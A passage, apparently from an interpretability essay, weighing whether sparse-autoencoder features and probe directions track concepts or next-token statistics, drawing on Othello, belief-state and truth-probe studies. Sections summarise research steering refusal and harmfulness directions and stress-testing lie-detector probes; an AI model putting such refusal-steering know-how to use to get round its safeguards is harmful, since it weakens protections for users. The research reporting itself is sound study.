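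The giraffe example is harder to answer this way, because its network is trained and the drawings of drinking giraffes may vary a lot. "Drinking" is a true, if coarse, description of the network's state, but the conceptual view also requires that the network compute the variable and use it. If the network also drew a pool of water whenever the neck was low and the legs were apart, it would have to combine those facts somewhere, and it might then have a variable for drinking. To find out, researchers would have to look at what later layers do with the feature, which label scores don't measure.

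The random models are just as much of a problem for the deflationary view. They predict text very badly, so their features cannot reflect anything learned about what tends to follow a passage, but the features' labels still fit.

### What a pass or a failure shows

Three readings of the danger feature lead to different expectations about the tests.

| Input | If it tracks danger | If it detects "hot" and "unattended" | If it tracks an upcoming warning |
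|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase without those words | active | inactive | active |
| French translation | active | inactive | active |
| Photograph of the smoking pan | active | inactive | active |
| Those words in a passage about a museum | inactive | active | inactive, unless they make a warning likelier |

A feature that fits the pattern in the third column doesn't represent the concept of danger, because it misses dangers described in other words and is active where there is no danger. But as with the phrase "went wrong", that doesn't necessarily mean it groups contexts with similar continuations. "Please wait by the entrance" and "The answer is 12. Wait" both contain the word "wait", but only the second is likely to lead to a correction. A feature that is equally active on both detects the word and doesn't track upcoming corrections.

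The insertion experiments don't settle which explanation is correct for the reasoning features. Putting "First, I need to" at the front of a web passage may well make a model expect step-by-step text, and a feature for upcoming reasoning would then correctly activate. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to measure how each insertion changes the text the model predicts.

Passing the tests doesn't show that a feature represents a concept either. Every paraphrase, translation and photograph of a danger also makes a warning likely to follow, so a feature that represents danger and one that predicts a warning would both be active on all of them.

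## Does the feature do more than make certain words likelier?

A feature for danger and a feature for upcoming warnings may be active on the same passages but affect the model differently. If the danger feature only made *careful* and *however* more likely, it would be a next-token statistic, even if it were active on dangers described in any language. If the model also used it to answer questions or judge a request, the next-token version of the deflationary view would be wrong about this feature. The continuation version might still be right, because it already covers the model's answers.

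### Direct and mediated effects

A feature can affect the output in two ways. Its direction can remain in the residual stream until the output matrix converts it into scores for tokens. Later layers can also read the direction and add something of their own. Suppose a feature with direction $\mathbf{d}$ is active with strength $f$ at layer $\ell$. Let $\mathbf{w}_t$ be the row of the output matrix for token $t$, and $\mathbf{u}_m$ what layer $m$ adds to the vector. Ignoring a rescaling step before the output, the feature changes the logit of $t$ by

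$$\Delta z_t = \underbrace{f\,\mathbf{w}_t^\top \mathbf{d}}_{\text{direct}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{m>\ell} \mathbf{w}_t^\top\big(\mathbf{u}_m^{\text{with}} - \mathbf{u}_m^{\text{without}}\big)}_{\text{mediated}} .$$

Neuronpedia's lists of promoted tokens cover only the feature's direct effect, which reaches only the next token because the feature's direction is in the vector at one position. The feature can affect words further on only if a later layer carries the information to their positions, so all of those effects are mediated.

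In an invented example, each vector has three numbers, and the danger feature adds $2 \times (1, 0.1, 0) = (2, 0.2, 0)$. The second number is the logit of "careful", and the third is the logit of "No". A later layer reads the first number. In a recipe, it adds 0.6 times that number to the logit of "careful". After the question "Is this safe?", it adds 0.9 times that number to the logit of "No" instead.

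| Token and context | Direct | Mediated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "careful" in the recipe | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| "No" in the recipe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "careful" after the question | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| "No" after the question | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

A list of promoted tokens would show a slight preference for "careful" but nothing about the answer to the question. The direct effect favours the same words in every context, while the mediated effect can depend on the rest of the text.

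A large mediated effect does not establish that a feature represents a concept. The feature might only be a rough signal that a warning is coming, which later layers turn into the right word for the context, such as *attention* in a French text.

### Why steering towards warnings is weak evidence

Suppose researchers add the danger feature's direction while a model is describing a picnic, and the model starts warning about wasps and undercooked chicken. On the conceptual view, the model now represents the picnic as dangerous. A feature that only groups contexts by what tends to follow them could also produce these warnings, just as it could have produced Claude 3 Sonnet's report of a nonexistent bug. On the next-token version, steering makes "be careful" likelier, and once the model has written those words, it is likely to name something to be careful about. The warnings are therefore not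 evidence for any one of these views over the others.

Successful steering is also a poor check on a feature's label. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models and gave each SAE two scores. One measured how well labels predicted when its features were active. The other measured how well its features steered the model towards the labelled concept while the text stayed fluent and followed instructions. The two rankings had a Kendall coefficient of about 0.30, where 1 means they agree on every pair of SAEs and 0 means they agree on half. The coefficient fell to about zero when they kept only the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. The study compared whole SAEs, so a particular feature's label and effect could still be linked, but these results give no reason to assume that they are.

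### Input scores and output scores

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) separately measures how well a feature matches the text the model has read and how strongly it influences the text the model produces. Both scores use the 20 tokens that the feature's direction promotes most.

For the input score, they took between 20 and 100 sentences on which a feature was strongly active and noted the token with the highest activity in each. If $T$ is the set of those tokens, the score is the share of them that also appear in the list:

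$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}.$$

For the output score, they gave the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and added the feature at ten times the strength of the most active feature. They then found the listed token that the model ranked highest. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, then

$$P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}} .$$

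The score is high if the feature makes the model likely to write one of the words on its own list.

They computed both scores for 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, 6,800 features in all. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Few features scored high on both, and about 60 per cent of the features had output scores below 0.01.

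One feature in layer 8 of the smaller model is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. When Arad and colleagues steered with it very strongly, the model repeated "school", as if the preceding word were "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Its direction promotes the word "hair", and steering with it moderately produced a sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

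The "primary" feature is a counterexample to the next-token version. Its direct effect is to make "primary" more likely, but that word doesn't usually follow itself. Later layers use the feature to predict "school". This doesn't support the conceptual view either, because the feature appears only to record which word the model has read. The "hair" feature fits the next-token version much better.

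Features in the middle layers scored low on both measures. Arad and colleagues suggest that these features play intermediate roles, as a variable for danger would. However, a feature with no clear role would also score low. Both scores depend on the list of tokens that a feature directly promotes, so they can be low for a feature that is active on hot oil and promotes "might", or for one that acts mainly through later layers. The output score is also based on only one next token after one neutral opening, which presents no danger to assess or safety question to answer.

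### Describing a feature by its effects

If a feature's inputs and effects differ, a label based on its activating examples may describe only the inputs. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared such labels with two kinds based on effects. The first kind uses the tokens that the feature's direction promotes or suppresses, so it covers only the direct effect. For the second, they held the feature at a high value on 32 random passages and recorded which tokens' logits changed most on average. This also captures indirect effects on those passages, but averaging hides effects that occur only in certain contexts.

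They tested the labels in two ways. In the input test, a language model used a feature's label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. In the output test, another model read three sets of texts, one produced by steering with the feature and two by steering with random features, and had to pick the set that matched the label. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

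Labels based on activating examples usually did better on the input test, and labels based on effects did better on the output test. For features from the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, labels from activating examples passed the output test 49.2 per cent of the time, compared with 56.5 per cent for labels from directly promoted tokens and 54.9 per cent for labels from measured logit changes. Combining the kinds of evidence improved results on both tests.

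Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two descriptions by hand for 100 features whose descriptions had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar for 41 features and had no clear connection for 13. For 23, the description of the effects was more general, and for the other 23, the descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together. One feature in this last group is active on text about business and competition, and promotes words about war. It seems to do so in contexts that call for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", so neither "competition" nor "war" is a good label for it.

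That feature is close to what the next-token version describes, since it responds to contexts where a particular word is likely. The discrepancies between descriptions are a reason to distrust labels, but they aren't evidence against either version of the deflationary view. Researchers should therefore examine what the danger feature is active on and what it changes before naming it.

### Effects on where the model looks

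Some features change how information moves through the text. In each attention head, the part of a layer that carries information between positions, the model compares a query from the current position with keys from that position and earlier ones. It then takes more information from the positions whose keys match best. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, worked out from the model's weights how features affect these matches. If feature $i$ is active at the current position and feature $j$ at an earlier one, their contribution to the match in head $h$ is

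$$s_{ij}^{(h)} = \frac{\big(\mathbf{d}_i \mathbf{W}_Q^{(h)}\big)\cdot\big(\mathbf{d}_j \mathbf{W}_K^{(h)}\big)}{\sqrt{n_h}} ,$$

where $\mathbf{W}_Q^{(h)}$ and $\mathbf{W}_K^{(h)}$ are the head's query and key matrices, $n_h$ is the length of its query vectors, and the directions have already gone through the layer's usual rescaling. No word has to become likelier for this number to be large.

They first counted the features that promote a coherent group of tokens. A feature qualified if its ten most promoted tokens resembled one another in both their spelling and their vectors, and if its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. On average, 24 per cent of features qualified in Gemma-2-2B and 26 per cent in Gemma-2-9B. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from almost zero in the first layers to over half in the last.

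Liu and Deng chose the cut-offs behind these percentages partly by inspection, so the other three-quarters of the Gemma features may still have important direct effects on words. In particular, a feature that promoted *careful*, *however* and *unless* might fail the spelling requirement, even though a warning feature should promote those words under the next-token version.

The stronger evidence comes from ablation. Researchers paired each token-coherent feature with another feature of equal length that was active at the same position, then removed each in turn. Removing the token-coherent feature had the larger effect on the logit of the token it most promoted in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the layer and model. They ran the same test on features identified from the weights as important to attention. Removing a feature expected to direct a position's attention towards a few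 others changed that attention more than removing its partner did in 93 to 100 per cent of pairs. For features expected to attract attention from later positions, the figure was 88 to 98 per cent.

So some features affect what information the model gathers, which a next-token score does not measure. This is evidence against the next-token version for those features, but not against the continuation version, because gathering the right information is part of predicting text. It is only weak evidence that the features represent concepts, since a feature that marked the start of a paragraph could direct attention just as effectively.

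### Are even single-word features necessary?

A feature for danger is hard to check because people can disagree about what counts as danger. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a much simpler case, features tied to one word and its variants. They removed each feature in turn and measured how much its word's logit changed wherever the feature was active. In 178 of the 208 layers they tested, across seven combinations of model and SAE, the logit fell significantly more than for matched control features.

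The effect of removing a feature depended on the feature's layer. In Gemma-2-2B, with Google DeepMind's SAEs, removal lowered the word's logit by an average of 0.02 for features in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 for those in the last quarter. Removing an early feature disturbed the layers between it and the output about seven times as much as removing a late one. Early features thus had mostly mediated effects, and late features had mostly direct effects.

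The late features are compatible with the next-token version. Researchers identified the features in this experiment by comparing their directions with the tokens' vectors, so some of the late ones may predict a word instead of recognising it. The early features fit that version badly because they act mostly by changing later computation. But like the "primary" feature, they could do this while representing only a word.

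The results also varied between families of SAEs. With the SAEs for two Llama-based models, removing a feature left the word's rank in the same layer within twice its original value in 96 to 98 per cent of cases. With Google DeepMind's SAEs for two Gemma models, it did so in 62 to 71 per cent. The models in this comparison differed too, but Cho and colleagues also found differences between SAE families within the same Gemma models when they compared features for the same words.

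If researchers ablate the danger feature and the model still gives warnings, other features may be supplying the same information. The result would show that the model can give warnings without this feature, but not that it doesn't use information about danger.

### Uncertainty without error, and error without uncertainty

A dissociation, in which one of two things that usually occur together occurs without the other, can give better evidence. Models are usually less certain when they are wrong, so a feature that is active on wrong answers may only track uncertainty. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, separated uncertainty from error in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B using multiple-choice questions with four options. They measured uncertainty as the entropy of the model's probabilities for the answers, which is lowest when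 one answer has all the probability and highest when all four are equally likely. They classed the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy as confident and the quarter with the highest as uncertain.

The researchers looked for features that were more active on uncertain correct answers than on confident correct ones, and for features that were more active on confident wrong answers than on confident correct ones. In Llama, they found 700 features that passed only the first comparison, 255 that passed only the second, and 102 that passed both. They then set features of each kind to zero.

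| Kind of feature | What happened when they set it to zero |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | One feature in Llama's last layer lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points, and the worst in Gemma by 8.7 |
| Error only | Accuracy changed by an average of −0.03 points in Llama and −0.01 in Gemma |
| Both | Removing 55 chosen features together raised Llama's accuracy from 61.9 to 63.0 per cent and cut entropy from 0.82 to 0.21 |

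Patel and colleagues chose the 55 features because removing each one alone reduced entropy without lowering accuracy, but they measured the effect of removing all 55 together on new questions. Random features chosen in the same way had almost no effect. The improvement in Gemma was smaller, from 67.7 to 67.9 per cent.

The next-token version predicts the uncertainty features, because the entropy they track in this experiment is itself a next-token statistic. The error-only features seem harder for it to explain. A model can be equally confident in a right answer and a wrong one, so a feature that distinguishes them carries information that the model's confidence does not.

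The evidence for such features is weak, however. Patel and colleagues tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests, so some may have passed by chance. When they compared the upper and lower halves of the entropy range instead of the outer quarters, only 7.5 per cent of Llama's error-only features were still classified that way. Within the confident quarter, wrong answers may have had slightly higher entropy than right ones, in which case the features could still be tracking uncertainty. Classifiers using the error-only features were little better than chance at predicting whether an answer was correct.

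Setting these features to zero had almost no effect, so even if they track errors, they don't meet the conceptual view's requirement that the model use them, at least on this task. They are also consistent with the continuation version, because a wrong answer makes a later correction more likely.

### Judging a request harmful without refusing it

Developers train assistant models to refuse harmful requests, so a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones could represent harm or simply prepare the model to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested this in Llama-2-Chat-7B, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Qwen2-Instruct-7B. They used harmful requests that the model had accepted and harmless requests that it had refused. A harmless request such as how to "kill the lights" in a room can look harmful because of the word "kill".

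The researchers examined the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that end the user's turn and begin the model's. The models refused harmful requests less often without the markers (58.9 per cent of the time instead of 96.0 in Llama 3), which suggested that the information behind a refusal might form partly at the markers.

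At each position, they averaged the activations for refused harmful requests and for accepted harmless ones, giving two centres $\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{RH}}$ and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{AH}}$. They then measured which centre the activations $\mathbf{h}$ for another request were closer to:

$$s(\mathbf{h}) = \cos(\mathbf{h}, \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{RH}}) - \cos(\mathbf{h}, \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{AH}}) .$$

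At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model accepted were on average closer to the harmful centre, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to the harmless centre. At the end of the prompt, the pattern reversed, and the requests grouped by whether the model refused them. In Llama 2, the reversal appeared only in later layers.

Zhao and colleagues next extracted two directions. The harmfulness direction was the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests, measured at the end of the request. The refusal direction was the same difference between refused and accepted requests, measured at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Yet when either direction was added to the activations for harmless requests,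 Llama 3 refused many of them, up to 94 per cent with the harmfulness direction and 100 per cent with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models. The steering results from Llama 3 alone would have given the researchers little reason to treat the directions as different.

To separate them, the researchers followed each request with a question about whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not. This reversed the usual connection between harm and refusal, because harmful requests now called for an agreeable word and harmless ones for a word typical of refusals.

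| Intervention | Usual answer | Answer after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Add harmfulness to a harmless request | No | tends to become "Certainly" |
| Add refusal to a harmless request | No | generally stays "No" |
| Subtract harmfulness from a harmful request | Certainly | tends to become "No" |
| Subtract refusal from a harmful request | Certainly | generally stays "Certainly" |

Stronger steering had larger effects, and Zhao and colleagues report similar results for all three models and for other wordings of the question.

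The harmfulness direction leads to a refusal when the model has to reply to a request, and to "Certainly" when it has to assess one. A fixed list of favoured words could not produce both results, so this direction does more than make certain next words likelier. That makes it much better evidence than steering that produces warnings. The refusal direction behaves much more like a fixed list, since it favours words of refusal even where they give the wrong assessment.

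This is limited evidence about features. Zhao and colleagues obtained their directions without an SAE, by averaging over requests they had already sorted. They note that the harmfulness features other researchers have found with SAEs often respond to dangerous trigger words. They also found that the harmfulness direction varies between categories of risk, so it may not be a single variable. The harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets, which may differ in topic and style as well as in harm. The refused harmless requests partly address this last concern, because they contain alarming words but still grouped with the other harmless requests.

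The continuation version is still compatible with the result, because the answer to a possible question about harm is also a continuation. But a defender can no longer say that the direction represents an upcoming refusal. They have to include that answer among the continuations it represents, even when nobody has asked the question and the model is about to accept the request.

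## Do models separate situations that call for the same next words?

Zhao, Huang and colleagues followed each request with a question about harm, so that harm and refusal called for different words. Researchers can also look for two different situations that call for the same words. A representation of the situation can differ between the two even though the next-token statistics are the same.

The board game Othello gives clear examples. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. It is Black's turn in both of the invented positions below, and the rest of the board doesn't matter.

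| Position | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty | white | black | white | black | empty |
| 2 | empty | white | black | black | black | empty |

In both positions, Black's only move in this row is to a, which turns the disc on b black. In position 1, White can then play on f, trapping the black disc on e between f and the white disc on d. In position 2, every disc in the row is now black, so White has no move there. The colour of the disc on d therefore affects White's options in this row but not Black's move before it.

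If a model's activations differ between such positions in a way that reflects the colour of d, they hold more than a next-token statistic. This difference would still fit the continuation version, because the positions lead to different games. If the activations don't differ, the model has no variable for d at that point. The set of legal moves is also only a proxy for the next-token probabilities. It determines them when games are played at random, but skilled players might prefer different moves in two positions that allow the same ones.

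### A board inside the activations

In 2023, Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a network with 25 million parameters, to predict legal moves in the game Othello from lists of earlier moves. They trained probes on its activations and found that the activations contained the state of the board, which had never been part of the network's input.

Later studies found that a linear probe could read the board and which discs a move had just turned over. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises this work as showing that the network first updates its record of the board, then uses it to work out the legal moves. Even a network with one layer and one attention head had a linear board representation, though it was stronger in deeper networks.

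These probes recover the colours of individual squares, so the activations contain more than the list of legal moves. But according to a 2024 analysis on LessWrong, Othello-GPT learned "a bag of heuristics", many separate rules of thumb that together compute the board. The board could still be a variable in the network if it is computed this way, but the network may not rely on the board as a whole.

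### Generalising from the board or from the legal moves

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by giving each Othello board a random label, 0 or 1. They trained an already trained network a little further on 100 labelled examples, then recorded the labels it gave to other move sequences. They did this for 100 different random labellings. If a network generalises from the board, it should give the same label to two sequences that lead to the same board, and its labels for sequences that lead to different boards should agree no more often than chance.

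The researchers scored how well a model treats the same board alike and how well it tells different boards apart, with 1 being perfect and 0 uninformative. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, was trained to predict Othello moves. It chose a legal move 99.9 per cent of the time, and scored 0.703 on the first measure and 0.624 on the second. A transformer that had never learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.708 and 0.843 after the same training on labels, so learning to predict moves had not made the network generalise more from the board.

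The researchers then divided the pairs of different boards by whether they allowed the same legal moves. The transformer scored 0.458 at telling boards apart when the legal moves were the same and 0.625 when they differed. The gap was statistically significant in all five types of network tested and was largest in a simple recurrent network, which scored 0.521 and 0.798. The gap was smaller in a game where a piece moves along a line of five positions, the middle three of which allow the same moves. There, the transformer scored 0.626 for pairs that allowed the same moves and 0.710 for other pairs.

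In another experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained networks to output the whole board. The predicted boards often contained errors but still had exactly the same legal moves as the true boards. The researchers conclude that the networks recover "enough of" the board to calculate which moves are legal.

These results partly support the next-token version of the deflationary view. A network that grouped boards purely by their legal moves would score 0 on pairs with the same moves, but the transformer scored 0.458. Boards that allow the same moves also tend to be similar in other ways. The 210 openings in the test all reach the same board after ten moves, so two boards with the same legal moves may well share most of their discs. A network that generalised from the board, but treated similar boards similarly, could also show a gap. Comparing pairs that differ by the same number of discs would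 help rule this out.

The same paper also contains evidence that networks learn about the board by learning to predict moves. The researchers trained transformers to judge which colour had more discs. A network first trained to predict moves was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for one without that training. For judging whether Black had more discs in the top or bottom half, the figures were 96.5 and 85.5 per cent. These answers depend on the discs, not on the legal moves. So the board information that probes find is useful for new tasks, even though the network doesn't reliably generalise from it when trained on only a few arbitrary labels.

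In a related experiment, researchers trained a transformer to predict simulated orbits, which it did almost perfectly, and then trained it to predict the force on each planet. When they fitted equations to its force predictions for five samples of solar systems, they got five different laws, none of them Newton's. The experiment shows that a network can predict very accurately without learning a variable it can reuse, but it didn't test situations with the same next token.

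### The same odds now and different odds later

Unlike board games, which have fixed rules, text is uncertain. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) studied sequences produced by hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and output a symbol at each step. One example repeats a cycle of a 0, a 1 and the result of a coin toss. An observer who starts at an unknown point in the cycle has to work out their position from the symbols.

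| Symbols seen | What the observer can infer | Chance that the next symbol is 0 | If it is 0, chance that another 0 follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | the coin toss is next | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 is next, with equal probability | 1/2 | 0 |

The two histories give the same odds for the next symbol and opposite predictions one step later. The observer's probabilities for the hidden states are called a belief state. If $\boldsymbol{\eta}$ is the current belief state, written as a row of probabilities, and the symbol $x$ appears, the new belief state is

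$$\boldsymbol{\eta}' = \frac{\boldsymbol{\eta}\,T^{(x)}}{\boldsymbol{\eta}\,T^{(x)}\,\mathbf{1}} .$$

The matrix $T^{(x)}$ holds the probability of outputting $x$ while moving from each hidden state to each other one. $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, which makes the result add up to 1.

The main test used a harder process, which outputs two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same odds for the next symbol. The researchers trained a four-layer transformer only to predict the next symbol, then used linear regression to look for the belief states in its activations. The distances between the points produced by the regression closely matched the distances between belief states, with an $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. They matched the distances between next-symbol probabilities much less closely, with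 an $R^2$ of 0.31.

These two numbers make the contrast look larger than it is, because the researchers had fitted the picture to the belief states before measuring distances in it. The success of the fit is stronger evidence. If the activations had held only next-symbol probabilities, no regression could have separated belief states that share those probabilities. The fit also improved during training as the network's predictions improved.

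The regression recovered the full set of belief states only from the activations of all the layers together, and the final layer represented them poorly. One would expect this if the network discards a distinction once it no longer affects the next symbol. If a variable is spread over several layers in this way, an SAE trained on only one of them could miss it.

Shai and colleagues explain why training on the next symbol preserves such distinctions. Two histories may give the same odds for the next symbol but different odds for later ones, and a network that has discarded the difference will predict those later symbols badly. The argument is strongest for recurrent networks, which carry all their information about earlier symbols forward in one internal state. A transformer can look back at earlier symbols and compute the difference when it becomes relevant, so Shai and colleagues call the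 implication for transformers "much less obvious". Their experiments found that their transformer kept the distinctions anyway, which the theory does not guarantee.

The result is strong evidence against the next-token version for these small networks, but the continuation version predicts it. Once the observer has seen enough symbols, the belief states correspond to the causal states that define that version's groups. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes the represented quantity as a probability distribution over the entire future. Infinitely many hidden mechanisms can produce the same sequences, so finding belief states doesn't show that a network represents the mechanism in any further sense.

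### Belief states in large language models

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for belief states in six open models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They prompted each model with 20,000 letters, such as "F Q V F Q", generated by one of 40 hidden Markov models. Nobody had trained the language models on such sequences, and the researchers designed 30 of the hidden Markov models for the study, so those 30 are unlikely to appear in the training data. The language models' predictions stopped improving after 5,000 to 10,000 letters. Linear probes could then read the belief states from the activations. The best $R^2$ for each combination of language model and hidden Markov model was between 0.83 and 0.99.

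The researchers compared this with how well they could recover the belief states from next-token probabilities alone. The comparison matters because any good predictor's activations reflect next-token probabilities, and a probe could partly reconstruct the belief state from those. The activations held additional information about the belief states, and more of it for processes where the theory predicts a larger difference. In one family of processes, next-token probabilities completely determine the belief state, and there the researchers found no additional information.

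Balcells and colleagues also changed the activations along the directions their probes had found. Moving them to an unrelated belief state made the model's predictions much worse, while inserting the correct one kept them about as good as before. This is weaker evidence that the model uses the additional information, because the researchers judged the effect by the next prediction. A belief state includes everything that determines the next-token probabilities, so the change could have worked through that part alone. An intervention that altered a later prediction but not the next one would be more informative.

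*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) hides a variable with eight states in text that reads naturally, rather than in a string of letters. The researchers steered the text along an SAE direction corresponding to each state, and the current state affects which state comes next. A linear probe could estimate the probabilities of the eight states from the activations of a model trained on this text, though more noisily than an ideal observer. The probe's $R^2$ was about 0.08 higher than for a control model that had seen the eight states equally often. The researchers attribute this gain to the model having learned how one state constrains the next. The gain is small, which suggests that much of what the probe read came from recognising the current state in the text.

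### True statements and likely ones

In ordinary language, truth is the best-studied property that doesn't always match how likely the text is. "The city of Paris is in France" is both true and likely. "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, but after "The city of Paris is not in", a language model still gives France the highest probability of any country. A direction that seems to represent truth might therefore represent only how likely the text is.

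Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that early probes for truth failed on such negated sentences. Using a published method, they trained probes on a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model with true and false statements on several subjects. On scientific facts the probes had not seen, accuracy was between 81 and 83 per cent, depending on the layer. On negated versions of those facts, it fell to between 37 and 41 per cent, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only between 53 and 60 per cent. The probes had evidently learned something that correlates with truth in simple positive sentences.

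A second method, which doesn't need labelled statements, looks for a direction that assigns a sentence and its negation probabilities that add up to 1. Levinstein and Herrmann found that the resulting probes were right only 50 to 57 per cent of the time, and that most of them just detected whether a sentence contained a negation.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, responded to these failures by using simpler statements and controlling for likelihood. They first measured how closely a statement's truth was related to the log probability that the largest Llama 2 model gave it.

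| Statements | Correlation between truth and log probability |
|---|---|
| Cities and the countries they are in | 0.85 |
| The same, with "not" | −0.63 |
| Spanish words and their English meanings | 0.95 |
| The same, with "not" | −0.89 |

They then made a dataset of 10,000 texts that were not factual statements. Each ended with either the most likely next word according to a LLaMA model or the hundredth most likely. Probes trained to separate these endings were accurate on the positive statements about Spanish words, where truth and likelihood nearly coincide, but did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be less likely. Probes trained on true and false statements transferred much better. In the two larger models, probes trained on comparisons such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their opposites were over 95 per cent accurate on the statements about Spanish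 words.

In the activations of the 13-billion-parameter model's early layers, the direction from false to true statements about cities was the reverse of the direction for their negations. The two directions became perpendicular in later layers and lined up in still later ones. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers may represent how closely two words are associated, such as "Beijing" and "China", and the later ones something more like truth.

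Marks and Tegmark's steering results are harder to interpret. They added directions to the activations for statements about Spanish words and measured how much this changed the model's judgment of whether each statement was true. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means the model judged false statements to be true as confidently as it did true ones, or the reverse. In the largest model, a direction from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.81 for making false statements seem true and 0.95 for making true ones seem false. A direction from the likelihood dataset scored 0.68 and 0.27, although it was a poor guide to truth. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the likelihood direction worked because truth and likelihood are closely related for these statements. Repeating the experiment on negated statements, where truth and likelihood conflict, would test this.

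The control shows that the truth direction doesn't just measure how likely the preceding words were. It could still reflect the words that follow, since a false statement may lead to a correction. Marks and Tegmark took their activations mostly at the full stop, without asking the model to judge the statement. They didn't measure whether the next token differs after true and false statements. It may well be much the same, which would count against the idea that the direction predicts the next token.

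### Truth, belief and plausibility

Even a probe that passes the likelihood control may not represent truth. Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that would fit the same data, including being both true and commonly believed, both true and easy to check, or accepted by scientists. Researchers can train a probe only on statements they can confidently label true or false, and those labels nearly always match common belief. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot separate truth from common belief.

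Recent studies use role-play to separate some of these properties. When a language model plays a conspiracy theorist, a false claim is often its most likely output. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight probes from earlier work on 8,916 responses from three models playing characters who reject established facts. Many of the probes failed, especially at telling correct from incorrect answers given by the same character. This comparison matters because a probe could otherwise succeed by detecting which character the model is playing.

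These failures show that a probe can work well on simple statements and still track something other than truth. That something need not be likelihood, because the probe might instead follow what the character believes, and a speaker's beliefs are also a concept. Von Klinski and colleagues call for training data in which truth isn't correlated with other concepts.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) examines claims that people in an earlier period believed but that are now known to be false. It warns that truth probes "may track coherence or likelihood", but also reports that the direction separating such claims from falsehoods that people of the time rejected is almost perpendicular to the truth direction. If the truth probe measured only how plausible a claim would sound coming from someone of that period, the two directions should be similar. This is evidence that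 truth and this kind of plausibility are distinct in the activations, though the probe could still be tracking another kind of plausibility.

The answer may also depend on the model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found consistent truth directions only in more capable models, which fits Marks and Tegmark's finding that probes generalise better in larger models. The 2025 paper does not establish whether the models use these directions when they predict text.

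### From known states to danger

The same test applies to the feature labelled "things that could go wrong". Suppose the minutes of two council meetings both end with "The next meeting will be on", but one council has heard about cracks in a bridge and the other about fresh paint. A date should follow in both cases. If the model gives the possible next tokens the same probabilities in both, but the feature is more active at "on" in the minutes about the cracks, the feature isn't a next-token statistic. Researchers can check those probabilities because the model outputs them.

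The control for likelihood also applies here, because accidents are often surprising and the feature might respond to unlikely events in general. A feature for danger should be more active on a drunk driver causing a crash, which is dangerous but not very surprising, than on a surprise party, which is unlikely but harmless.

The correct answer can be calculated in the simpler cases, since the moves in Othello determine a disc's colour and a formula gives the belief state after "1, 0". *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), which studies interacting agents, relies on this by specifying a process, calculating its belief states exactly and then checking whether a network has learned them. But nobody can calculate from a forum post whether lending most of one's savings to a friend counts as something that could go wrong. The answer depends on how likely and how serious a loss must be to count, and careful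 readers may disagree.

Planting a danger variable in generated text would give researchers labels to check a model against, but the labels wouldn't be independent. If researchers steered the text with an SAE direction labelled "danger", a model trained on that text might learn to track the direction's effects. This would show that models can track such a variable, but not that the direction represents danger, which is the point in dispute.

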